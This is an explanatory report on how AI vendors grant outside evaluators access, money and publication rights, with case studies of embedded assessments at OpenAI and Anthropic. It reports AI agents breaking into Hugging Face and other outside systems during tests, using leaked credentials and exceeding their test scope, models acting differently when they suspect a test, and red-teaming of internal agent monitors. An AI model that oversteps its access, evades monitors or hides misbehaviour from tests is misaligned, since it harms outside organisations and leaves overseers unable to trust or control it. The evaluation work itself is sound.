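# How AI companies take part in independent safety evaluation: access agreements, funding and advisory boards

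## Who evaluates AI products from outside, and how vendors take part

In independent AI evaluation, people outside an AI company test its systems or examine its safety practices. The vendor is the company that develops or sells the system, and the evaluator is the outside organisation that does this work. An evaluation programme is an evaluator's continuing effort rather than a single test. Vendors also test their own systems and publish some of the results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models.

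OpenAI has let outside organisations test its models before release since GPT-4 in 2023, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced embedded assessments, which give outsiders access to internal systems, staff and documents comparable to an employee's. Most of this is voluntary. Illinois has passed a law that will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028, but *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes a practice that still depends on the goodwill of a few companies.

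### Why outsiders test, and why they need the vendor

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons not to leave testing to the vendor. First, a vendor's staff cannot foresee everything that will go wrong once millions of people use a system, and close-knit teams tend to dismiss their own doubts. Second, the vendor has to judge whether its own product is too dangerous to sell while racing competitors to market, which puts pressure on its safety staff to test less or sign off early. The paper cites the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning of what happens when regulators let a manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

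Some evidence suggests that outside testing helps. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then fixed them. It is hard to know how often this happens because vendors disclose outside tests unevenly. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, sent AI companies a questionnaire, and one replied that it preferred not to name the organisations it had used.

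Vendors have their own reasons to invite outside evaluators. Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can read that material and give the public their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues expect a credible outside assessment to help a vendor win government and corporate customers and to make its risks easier to insure.

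Anyone with an account can test the public product by typing in requests and recording the answers. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had no more access than this at the end of 2025. It is enough to learn whether a chatbot gives a teenager bad medical advice, but a poor way to learn what the underlying model can do, because a refusal looks the same whether or not the model could have answered. Only the vendor can supply the further access that evaluators want. They want a helpful-only model, a version the vendor has trained to answer any request, to measure capabilities, and the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, when they suspect it of underperforming on purpose.

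Some dangers also arise before there is a public product to test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal security evaluation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) uses the incident to argue that tests of the finished model come too late. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive their overseers, adds that much of the risk lies in a company's procedures, which prompting the model cannot reveal. One example is whether the company's monitoring covers every internal use of a model. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it had an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing holds regardless.

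Vendors have some influence even over tests of their public products. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that researchers who probe models risk losing their accounts or receiving legal threats. This risk has led to calls for a safe harbour, a promise not to act against people who test in good faith within agreed limits.

### Vendor, contractor, evaluator

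Whether an outside tester is independent depends on who chooses the questions. When a vendor tests its own system, its staff choose the questions, run the tests and interpret the answers. A contractor provides labor or expertise, but the vendor stays in charge. An independent evaluator decides for itself what to ask and how.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are leading AI companies, distinguishes in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) between work that supplements the developer's own capacity and "robustness" assessments, in which outsiders choose their own methods. Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red teamers, people who try to make a model misbehave. Together they spoke 45 languages, according to the company's account in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. They were valuable mainly because they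 could cover areas that OpenAI's own staff could not. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, came closer to a robustness assessment when it tested GPT-5 with its own exam, the Virology Capabilities Test.

Plenty of work falls in between. For later models, OpenAI asked a panel of specialists to score how much a helpful-only model would help a novice. OpenAI chose that question, but the specialists devised the biological scenarios they tried on the model.

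Outsiders may also review the vendor's tests instead of repeating them. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI retrained it to be as dangerous as possible to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve. Few outside organisations had the resources for such an experiment, so OpenAI invited reviewers to criticise its methods. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to their comments and explained why it rejected some recommendations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar six-week review of the company's internal tests for deception and related behaviour. Such reviews can expose a badly designed test, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that they will miss mistakes in how a well-designed test was run unless the reviewers run it again.

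Assessors that a vendor describes as independent may still work under the vendor's terms. OpenAI has published sample terms for organisations that assess its models before release, including ones whose work it calls independent. The terms refer to the assessor as "Supplier" and class its work product as OpenAI's confidential information.

### Kinds of evaluation programme

Government institutes test AI models on behalf of the state. The best known, the UK AI Security Institute, examines models before release by agreement with their developers. Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments could do all the testing themselves, because governments struggle to hire specialists and keep pace with new models. They propose that governments set standards for private evaluators instead. Members of the network of institutes also do not have equal authority. In a joint exercise in 2025, Kenya's institute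 built test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated material into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models.

Research nonprofits get most of their money from grants and donations and tend to choose what they study. Of these, METR appears most often in vendors' announcements. It measures how much AI systems can do without human help and assesses the risks.

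Commercial testers sell evaluation as a service. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) gives the example of Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor that evaluates AI systems for clients. A tester's client may be the vendor or a business that wants to buy an AI system, and in the second case the tester has no obligations to the vendor. Booz Allen's head of AI complained to Curi that many existing evaluations measure performance and neglect issues such as how often a model writes insecure code. Booz Allen sells a competing service, but others make the same criticism.

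Consumer rating programmes are aimed at the public. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews films and apps for parents, also publishes risk ratings of chatbots, and the Youth AI Safety Institute focuses on products that young people use. The Future of Life Institute grades companies instead of products. Part of what it knows about outside testing comes from what companies chose to write in its questionnaire, so a rater can depend on vendors without signing a contract with them.

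Benchmark consortia maintain standard tests for comparing different vendors' systems. MLCommons, whose members include technology companies and universities, runs AILuminate, which uses a large set of prompts to measure how often a chatbot gives harmful answers. Some member companies help write the test used to evaluate their own systems.

### Evaluation, audit and rating

People use the terms "evaluation", "verification", "audit" and "rating" loosely, and a vendor benefits when the public believes a week of prompting was an audit. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation broadly, as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. Verification is narrower and confirms whether a particular claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power went into training. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's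 records, technology and conduct, then gives assurance that the organisation's claims are accurate or that it meets a standard. A rating reduces findings to a grade on a common scale so that non-experts can compare products.

An evaluator, an auditor and a rater can all reach correct findings about the same chatbot, but none of those findings can replace another. For example, the evaluator might find that the chatbot gave instructions for self-harm in 3 of 200 conversations. The auditor might confirm the vendor's claim that a safety filter covers every account, and the rater might mark the product "high risk" for children under thirteen.

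There is a serious argument that AI audits are premature. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies do not make standard, structured safety claims that could be cleanly confirmed or refuted, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether a system might try to escape human control. An auditor would therefore have little to audit against. Brundage and colleagues partly agree. They wrote that auditing of frontier AI (the most capable systems) did not yet exist in their full sense, though they counted METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first examples at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Cotra's objection is strongest for predictions about future misbehaviour. It is much weaker for factual claims that an outsider with enough access could check now, such as whether a company's monitors cover all its internal systems.

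### Access, money and seats

A vendor can take part in an evaluation programme by granting access, giving money, or taking or offering an advisory seat.

Access ranges from early use of a finished model to working on site at the company. By default, OpenAI offers assessors models that are public or ready for release, and it gives deeper access when it judges that a test requires it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four organisations in its pilot: Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic has begun with METR and is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. An access agreement, the contract or memorandum behind such an arrangement, sets what the evaluator may see, use, keep and publish.

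Vendors can support evaluators through fees, donations, membership dues or free use of their models. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation that does not depend on the results. Some assessors decline it on principle, so an evaluator can accept access without taking the vendor's money.

Vendors' employees advise evaluators, for example in the working groups where a consortium drafts its tests, and outside experts advise vendors. OpenAI, for instance, has an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI and a Global Physician Network, which help guide its work on mental health and users' well-being. Advising a vendor is a different job from testing its product and publishing the results. An advisory seat also differs from a seat on a governing board, whose members can make decisions for the organisation. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*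 (September 2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations, would bar frontier AI companies from owning or governing the evaluators they embed, but it does not address advisory seats.

### Independence as four questions

Vendors and evaluators both use "independent" as a yes-or-no label. Anthropic's test is that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Adan and colleagues focus on whether the evaluator can use its own judgement over methods and interpretation, and communicate its findings, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and models. They add that an evaluator may be free to publish but rely on precarious resources, or have ample resources but face restrictions on what it publishes. Kalkar and colleagues write that frontier companies now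 largely control, among other things, who conducts the tests, who pays and what becomes public.

It is clearer to split the word into four questions:

1. Who picks the evaluator? OpenAI and Anthropic selected the organisations in their embedded assessments. A regulator, a customer or the evaluator itself could do the picking instead.
2. Who pays? The AI Evaluator Forum's letter rules out payment that depends on the findings, and asks for funding that would survive an unflattering result. It does not rule out vendor money altogether.
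3. Who controls access? This goes a long way towards deciding which questions an evaluator can ask at all. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access; the pilot that followed looked much more restrictive, as NPR reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).
4. Who controls publication? OpenAI reviews and approves what its assessors publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which announces four months' work by a team of six inside OpenAI, Apollo treats as essential its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of that work.

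An evaluator can be independent of a vendor in some ways but not others. In a hypothetical case, a university laboratory wins a foundation grant to study whether chatbots give usable advice on making poisons. It chose the subject and the product itself, and no vendor pays it. The public chatbot refuses nearly every request, so the laboratory asks the vendor for a helpful-only model. The vendor agrees to three weeks of access and keeps the right to approve the paper. The vendor still has no role in selecting or funding the laboratory, but it now controls access to the model and publication of the results. If the laboratory had tested only the public product, it could have published without the vendor's approval, but it would have studied a much narrower question.

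METR takes no funding from frontier developers, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

The four questions do not cover everything. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. AI companies and safety officials answer such criticism, with some justification, by saying that the research community has always been small and that former lab employees are well suited to evaluating models. Kalkar and colleagues also describe a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps heavily with the vendors' own staff, but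 they warn that people who share friends, careers and a view of what is risky may overlook the same things, regardless of who pays them.

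## What access vendors grant and on what conditions

A vendor can limit an evaluator to typing questions into the finished product, or it can issue a company laptop and give access to its code, records and staff. Most engagements fall in between. The depth of access determines which claims about a model an evaluator can check, and deeper access usually brings stricter conditions on time, equipment and what information the evaluator may take away.

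### From the public product to the model's reasoning

Even a thorough test of a public product can miss much of what the model can do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of a UK AI Security Institute test on simulated computer networks. When the institute raised the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the small units of text a model reads and writes, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. An evaluator who couldn't afford the larger budget would have underestimated the model without knowing it. Results also depend on the harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, tracks its progress and lets it retry during long tasks. OpenAI now advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models, and asks those who measure capabilities to run at least a baseline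 through Codex, its own coding agent. The advice should make results more accurate, though evaluators then rely on the vendor for part of their method.

Access to early versions of a model lets an evaluator report problems while the vendor can still fix them. OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints of GPT-5, which are copies saved before release, and some of its own test results. Checkpoints from the middle of training can also show how a behaviour developed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research organisation GovAI, reports that during one stage of training, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 mentioned being tested rose from 2% to more than 20%. Testing only the released model could miss a change like this, because a model can learn to stop voicing such thoughts.

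Helpful-only models and versions with fewer safeguards help evaluators measure a model's abilities separately from its safeguards. OpenAI let cybersecurity and biosafety testers try GPT-5 with and without its safety mitigations. The difference between the results indicates how much a malicious user would gain by defeating the safeguards.

Access to a model's chain of thought can change how evaluators interpret a good result. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly on a test if a high score might lead OpenAI to block its release or train the ability away. GPT-5.5 answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples Apollo found signs in its reasoning that it suspected a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), compared with 0% of the comparison samples. GPT-5.5 may have answered honestly because it suspected it was being tested. METR and Apollo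 have had access to the chain of thought in their OpenAI evaluations since GPT-5.

### Documents, staff and live systems

An evaluator with access to a vendor's internal results and risk reports can check the vendor's argument as well as its model. METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, so it could compare the full case with the public version. METR (2026) also reviewed the discussion of automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. An evaluator can find flaws like these by reading carefully, but it is much harder to tell from documents whether the vendor has left something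 out or whether a safeguard works as described.

Staff who build and run safety systems can fill some of these gaps because they know things that nobody has written down. Evaluators can also compare what staff say with the official account. But Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves around evaluators, or move sensitive conversations to channels that evaluators cannot see.

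An evaluator has to try a safeguard on the live system to find out whether it works. When METR tested Anthropic's internal monitoring, it found some weaknesses that were "highly non-obvious" to anyone without technical knowledge of the company's infrastructure. If a vendor built a replica for off-site testing, outsiders would struggle to confirm that it still matched the real systems, which keep changing as the company retrains its models and gives them new tools and permissions.

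### What evaluators agree to in return

OpenAI's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements and accept tighter security when they receive sensitive access. Evaluators also set their own restrictions. METR gives every unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even when both people in a conversation know which company made the model. Only the researchers on an evaluation can see what the model writes. METR also checks the backgrounds of new staff, controls which programs can run on their computers and logs activity on most of its platforms. It warns staff that even confirming that METR lacks access to something can reveal information. This discretion helps persuade vendors to share, but it also means that the public may not hear about an evaluation while it is under way.

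Some conditions protect the evaluator. For example, OpenAI offers zero data retention where a test needs it, which means it does not store the evaluator's prompts or the model's answers. This helps evaluators keep their test questions secret.

Vendors worry about theft and competitors. When an evaluator works remotely, login credentials pass over the internet, and a thief who gained deep access could copy the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or remove its safety controls. Working on the vendor's premises reduces that danger, but visitors overhear conversations and learn how engineers approach problems, which a rival would like to know. Charnock and colleagues list the usual remedies: company-managed laptops, activity logs, personnel vetting, escorts in sensitive areas and limits on copies. Sometimes a company's lawyers review an evaluator's notes before they leave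 the site.

These remedies have precedents. When European Central Bank inspectors visit a bank, the bank must give them a lockable office and read-only access to the relevant systems. In American patent cases, an expert may have to read the other side's source code on that side's secured computers, without taking copies. But bank inspectors have legal authority, while most AI evaluators have only a contract, so strict controls can weaken the evaluation. For example, activity logs could show the vendor which suspicions an evaluator is pursuing, and a vendor that controls the notes can withhold evidence the evaluator needs to defend its findings.

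Vendors also fear that an evaluator's records will end up in court. A US federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues suggest procedures for handling such orders, but they think vendors will largely have to accept the risk that evaluators find something embarrassing, since finding such things is part of the purpose of an evaluation.

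No contract can list everything an evaluator will want to see. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a vendor grant any further request unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and tell the evaluator that reason. In its account of its external testing, OpenAI promises deeper access when an evaluation requires it, but sets out no procedure for challenging a refusal.

### Outside tests that reached the open internet

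The case for strict conditions grew stronger in August 2026, when OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models had gone beyond the limits of two outside cybersecurity tests in July. Both evaluators had been working with reduced safeguards to measure what the models could do.

The UK AI Security Institute started one of the tests on July 25. It told the models to attack a set of simulated networks and deliberately gave them live internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. It specified which networks they could attack but did not explicitly tell them what they could do on the internet. The institute later identified 19 events outside the intended scope. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which registered accounts with outside services and used an access token that another company's agent had left in public view. The other 17 involved another company's models. The institute's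 security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on July 28, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. OpenAI heard about the incident on August 3, six days later.

Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, meant to cut its test off from the internet and told the models they had no connection, but a configuration mistake left the connection open. The invented name of one target happened to match a real web address, and a model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. Irregular notified OpenAI on July 29 and paused the evaluations.

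OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside testing but did not immediately announce new duties for evaluators. The review is to include how OpenAI assesses requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, what isolation and monitoring it expects, how testers should handle credentials, when they should stop a test and how they should report an incident. Contract terms on these points would be reasonable, though small evaluators might struggle to meet them.

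Vendors have made similar mistakes themselves, so the incidents are a poor argument for keeping such tests inside the companies. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models reached the internet from misconfigured tests and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The Hugging Face break-in also began in OpenAI's own testing.

### METR at Anthropic, March 2026

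In the first embedded assessment of a frontier AI company, David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and restrain AI agents inside the company. The purpose was to find weaknesses and to learn how an outsider could work there. According to METR (2026), Anthropic gave Rein substantial access to the relevant systems and information, and its staff answered questions throughout.

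Rein found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. Anthropic fixed some of them, one within a day, and METR judged that none severely undermined the main claims in the company's sabotage report. Rein expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a badly misaligned model, probably within days or weeks, but not every attack. METR does not mention any request that Anthropic refused. The exercise was limited mainly by its size, as one person examined part of the company's defences for three weeks.

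Anthropic received Rein's 26-page report, and some METR staff received a redacted version, so most of Rein's colleagues did not see the full findings. The public first got a short summary. METR released more detail in May in its *Frontier Risk Report* on four companies.

### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face break-in led to another embedded assessment. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to analyse the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one Redwood employee contracted to METR arrived on July 29.

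The parties had agreed on seven questions that day, including which models took part, how they reasoned and cooperated, and whether they tried to hide their actions. OpenAI proposed one of the seven, which was whether the design of the original test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI also chose the period to be investigated, June 26 to July 13, although the agents continued to compromise its own infrastructure after that. The investigators could therefore explain much of what the agents had done, but could not judge how OpenAI had managed the danger.

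METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much an investigation can depend on the time allowed. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, for a total of six days. During the first two visits they worked from about 285 transcripts of the agents' activity, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and they pointed out that the selection might be incomplete. On the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which they already had. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, all with the raw chain of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. METR substantially revised its report after each return visit. If the investigation had ended after two days, it would have relied on a narrow sample chosen by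 the company under investigation.

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. This made rate limits important, because they cap how much text an evaluator can put through a model in a given time. OpenAI first set the limit at 40 million tokens a minute, then raised it to 180 million and finally to 400 million. It also switched off cybersecurity filters that had obstructed the analysis. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free credits.

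Even so, the three investigators could not read everything and had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis. That analysis ran to well over a thousand pages, contained mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often accepted the point of view of the agents under investigation. GPT-5.6 Sol was also an awkward choice for this work because about 5% of the agents in the break-in were copies of it. METR saw no specific sign that it had lied but could not rule this out.

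Nearly all the other agents were copies of an unreleased research model, which the investigators could not run. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model and said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also had to request data from OpenAI's infrastructure rather than search for it themselves. OpenAI told them it lacked the time and computing power to reconstruct exactly when individual actions occurred.

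According to The Decoder, METR thinks future investigators should be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. At OpenAI, the investigators had extensive transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine researchers, so they could describe the behaviour in detail. They could not establish where it came from because they had no access to the main model or its training data.

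OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could publish the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. A private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it. METR also acknowledged that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected its judgement in drafting and negotiating redactions, though it stood by its findings.

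### A separate test of OpenAI's monitoring

Eight days before the incident investigators arrived, one employee of METR and one of Redwood began a three-week test of the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents for misbehaviour. Their access, described in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), was deeper than the incident investigators' access. They could read OpenAI's internal code, the monitor's configuration and company documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found previously unknown weaknesses and wrote a 61-page report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff.

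METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal agent monitoring as it stood on July 21, the day they started, and earlier. OpenAI was already changing the system, and METR did not publish its account until October 22. OpenAI told METR that it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR had not checked, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). An evaluator who leaves after three weeks has to rely on the vendor's account of any later repairs.

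### METR's return to Anthropic

METR's October 2026 assessment at Anthropic had the broader purpose of finding out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the company's use of AI. Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

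METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate drew on internal records, so no outsider could have made it in the same way from Anthropic's public products.

METR stated at the top of its report that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic justified its extensive redactions by saying that the details could help other AI developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The table is useful, but deeper access had given METR more evidence that nobody else could check. Much of the hidden evidence had several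 plausible interpretations, and readers have to trust METR's choice among them.

Despite redaction, METR was able to disagree with Anthropic in public. As part of the same assessment, Anthropic gave METR a private version of its August 2026 risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

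### Promises of employee-like access

The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised more than occasional embedded assessments. Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues describe this as ongoing access for an outside team, with desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk assessors. Sam Altman later promised evaluators employee-level access at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support for the idea.

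By November, both companies had begun to deliver more access to outside evaluators. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic went well beyond Rein's visit in March, although the work started on August 12 and may partly predate Amodei's promise. OpenAI's pilot, which includes Apollo's four-month stay, is also a much larger commitment than a visit of a few days. But a project with an end date falls short of ongoing access, and the restrictions that NPR reported in OpenAI's pilot limit access further.

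Charnock and colleagues want vendors to grant deeper and longer access. On depth, they argue for access parity, which means an evaluator should be able to see what the vendor's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers can see. An evaluator who receives only material that the vendor has selected will struggle to notice what is missing. With an employee's access, the evaluator can compare the official account with the systems and with what staff say. Charnock and colleagues would start with the monitoring of internal agents, the permissions and security controls on those agents, and the alignment of the models.

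They argue that evaluators should be present continuously. A vendor can change its models, tools and monitoring soon after a fixed visit ends, leaving the findings partly out of date. A vendor that decides when to invite evaluators may also choose a time when it expects a good result. Permanent evaluators could check repairs and would already know the systems when something went wrong. American regulators do this in other industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has a continuous presence at those with more than $500 billion in assets.

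Experience at OpenAI supports much of this argument. The incident investigators improved their report each time they returned, and the evaluators who tested the monitoring could not say whether OpenAI had repaired it. Some questions may not need a permanent team, however. Charnock and colleagues accept that periodic visits may be enough where systems change slowly, though they expect few such cases at frontier companies. Until continuous assessment is practical, they would accept regular visits of flexible length, with further visits after serious incidents or major changes. Unannounced visits would make it harder for a vendor to prepare a flattering picture, but they are difficult to arrange when evaluators first need vetting and company equipment.

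Continuous presence would require the vendor to assign engineers, lawyers and security staff to support the evaluators, and would expose more of its secrets for longer. Evaluators who work beside a company's employees for months may also become less willing to criticise them, though rotating staff could reduce this problem. Charnock and colleagues expect the benefits to substantially outweigh these drawbacks, but the handful of engagements so far provide little evidence of how large the drawbacks of a permanent arrangement would be.

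The shortage of evaluators may be the harder limit. Few organisations can do this work, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that they may have to move staff from research and pre-release testing to do it. METR used the equivalent of two and a half people for eleven weeks at Anthropic to study essentially one question. A permanent team covering all three proposed subjects would need more people than that at every company that agreed to host one.

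## Confidentiality and control over what is published

Evaluators with deep access learn much more than they can publish. They normally sign a contract before the work begins that sets what they may publish, when neither side knows what they will find. AI companies have legitimate secrets to protect, and a careless report could help a rival or a hacker. But a clause that protects a training method can also keep a dangerous flaw out of the report, and readers often cannot tell whether this has happened.

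### OpenAI's contract terms

In November 2025, OpenAI published what it called illustrative excerpts from its agreements with organisations that test its models before release. The excerpts come from at least two forms of agreement, one that treats the evaluator as a "Supplier" performing services for OpenAI and another that refers to a "Researcher". An evaluator may have signed neither form, and the full agreements may contain exceptions that OpenAI did not publish.

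Under the supplier terms, an evaluator can use its own work product for research, education and academic publication, but not commercially. It either keeps this right or receives it back from OpenAI under a licence. It must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without prior written permission, and it must submit anything it wants to publish for OpenAI's written approval.

OpenAI defines confidential information very broadly, to include the evaluator's work product and the terms of the agreement as well as OpenAI's own finances, customers, technology and research. A finding is therefore confidential as soon as the evaluator makes it, and the evaluator can't freely tell its readers what restrictions it accepted. Evaluators can discuss the excerpts OpenAI has published, since public information is no longer confidential, but the rest of the agreement remains confidential.

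The outputs of non-public models are also confidential, as is anything the evaluator creates or discovers by using them. A model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the date the evaluator proposes to publish. This definition applies to individual versions and snapshots, so a product's launch does not free an evaluator to discuss earlier versions that were never made public.

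The supplier terms exempt information that is already public through no fault of the evaluator, that the evaluator can show it already had, or that it rightfully received from someone else. An evaluator could use these exemptions to protect test questions it wrote before the engagement, but not to warn the public about a danger it found in an unreleased model.

The researcher terms are looser. Confidentiality ends two years after OpenAI discloses the information, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. Researchers can include results from a generally available version in a non-commercial publication without asking OpenAI, but they need written approval to include results from any other version. They may disclose what a law or court order requires, but they must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings.

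Evaluators have been able to publish substantial work under the approval clause, including METR's report on GPT-5, Apollo Research's on o1 and Irregular's on GPT-5, all of which OpenAI approved. But these examples don't show how often OpenAI refused permission, or how often an evaluator dropped a finding because it expected a refusal. The published excerpts also set no deadline for OpenAI to respond, and a few months' delay can make a report on an AI model obsolete.

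### A flaw in a version that never ships

Suppose an evaluator tests an early version of a model in March and finds that it deletes the logs of its own actions when it detects no monitoring. OpenAI retrains the model and launches a later version in June, without ever releasing the March version.

Before the launch, the evaluator can report the flaw to OpenAI, which is the point of early testing. Both sets of terms bar it from publishing anything about the flaw without written approval.

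The launch changes little, because the March version is still unreleased. Under the supplier terms, the evaluator needs OpenAI's approval to publish for as long as that is the case, and the published excerpts contain no expiry date. Under the researcher terms, the evaluator could publish after two years unless the finding counted as a trade secret, but the model would probably be out of use by then.

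The evaluator could also run its own tests on the June model. If that model still deletes its logs, an evaluator under the researcher terms can publish the result in a non-commercial paper. But it can't say that it found the same behaviour in March and told OpenAI, so readers would not learn that OpenAI launched the model after a warning.

An evaluator under the supplier terms is in a more awkward position. If it tests the June model for OpenAI, the results are work product and need approval. If it tests the model separately, with an ordinary account, the results look like its own. But the supplier terms forbid it to use confidential information for anything except its services to OpenAI, and it knew where to look only because of the March tests. A court might not read the clause so strictly, but a small nonprofit would probably ask permission rather than test the clause in court. The researcher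 terms partly solve this problem by exempting information that an organisation develops independently through staff who have never had access to OpenAI's proprietary information, so a colleague who knew nothing about the March tests could study the June model freely.

If the retraining worked, the evaluator will find nothing wrong with the June model. Unless OpenAI approves the disclosure, the public will never learn that a serious flaw appeared during development or that outside testing caught it. This can hurt OpenAI too, since the episode would be good evidence that its testing works.

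### From silence to editorial control

Charnock and colleagues list four levels of public disclosure: no information, a statement that a review took place, a summary report and a detailed report. The level of detail is separate from who has the final say. A vendor might require line-by-line approval of a long report, or let the evaluator publish a short one without changes. Based on both detail and control, publication rights rank roughly as follows, from weakest to strongest for the evaluator.

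| Arrangement | What the vendor can do | What the public can learn |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | Keep the whole evaluation secret | Nothing, including whether a review took place |
| Notice only | Keep the findings secret | That a review took place |
| Vendor approval | Block the report or insist on changes | Whatever the vendor accepts |
| Redaction on listed grounds | Remove specified kinds of information | The evaluator's conclusions, with some evidence missing |
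| Factual check only | Point out mistakes, which the evaluator may or may not correct | Whatever the evaluator decides to publish after hearing the vendor |
| Full editorial control | Nothing before publication | Whatever the evaluator decides to publish |

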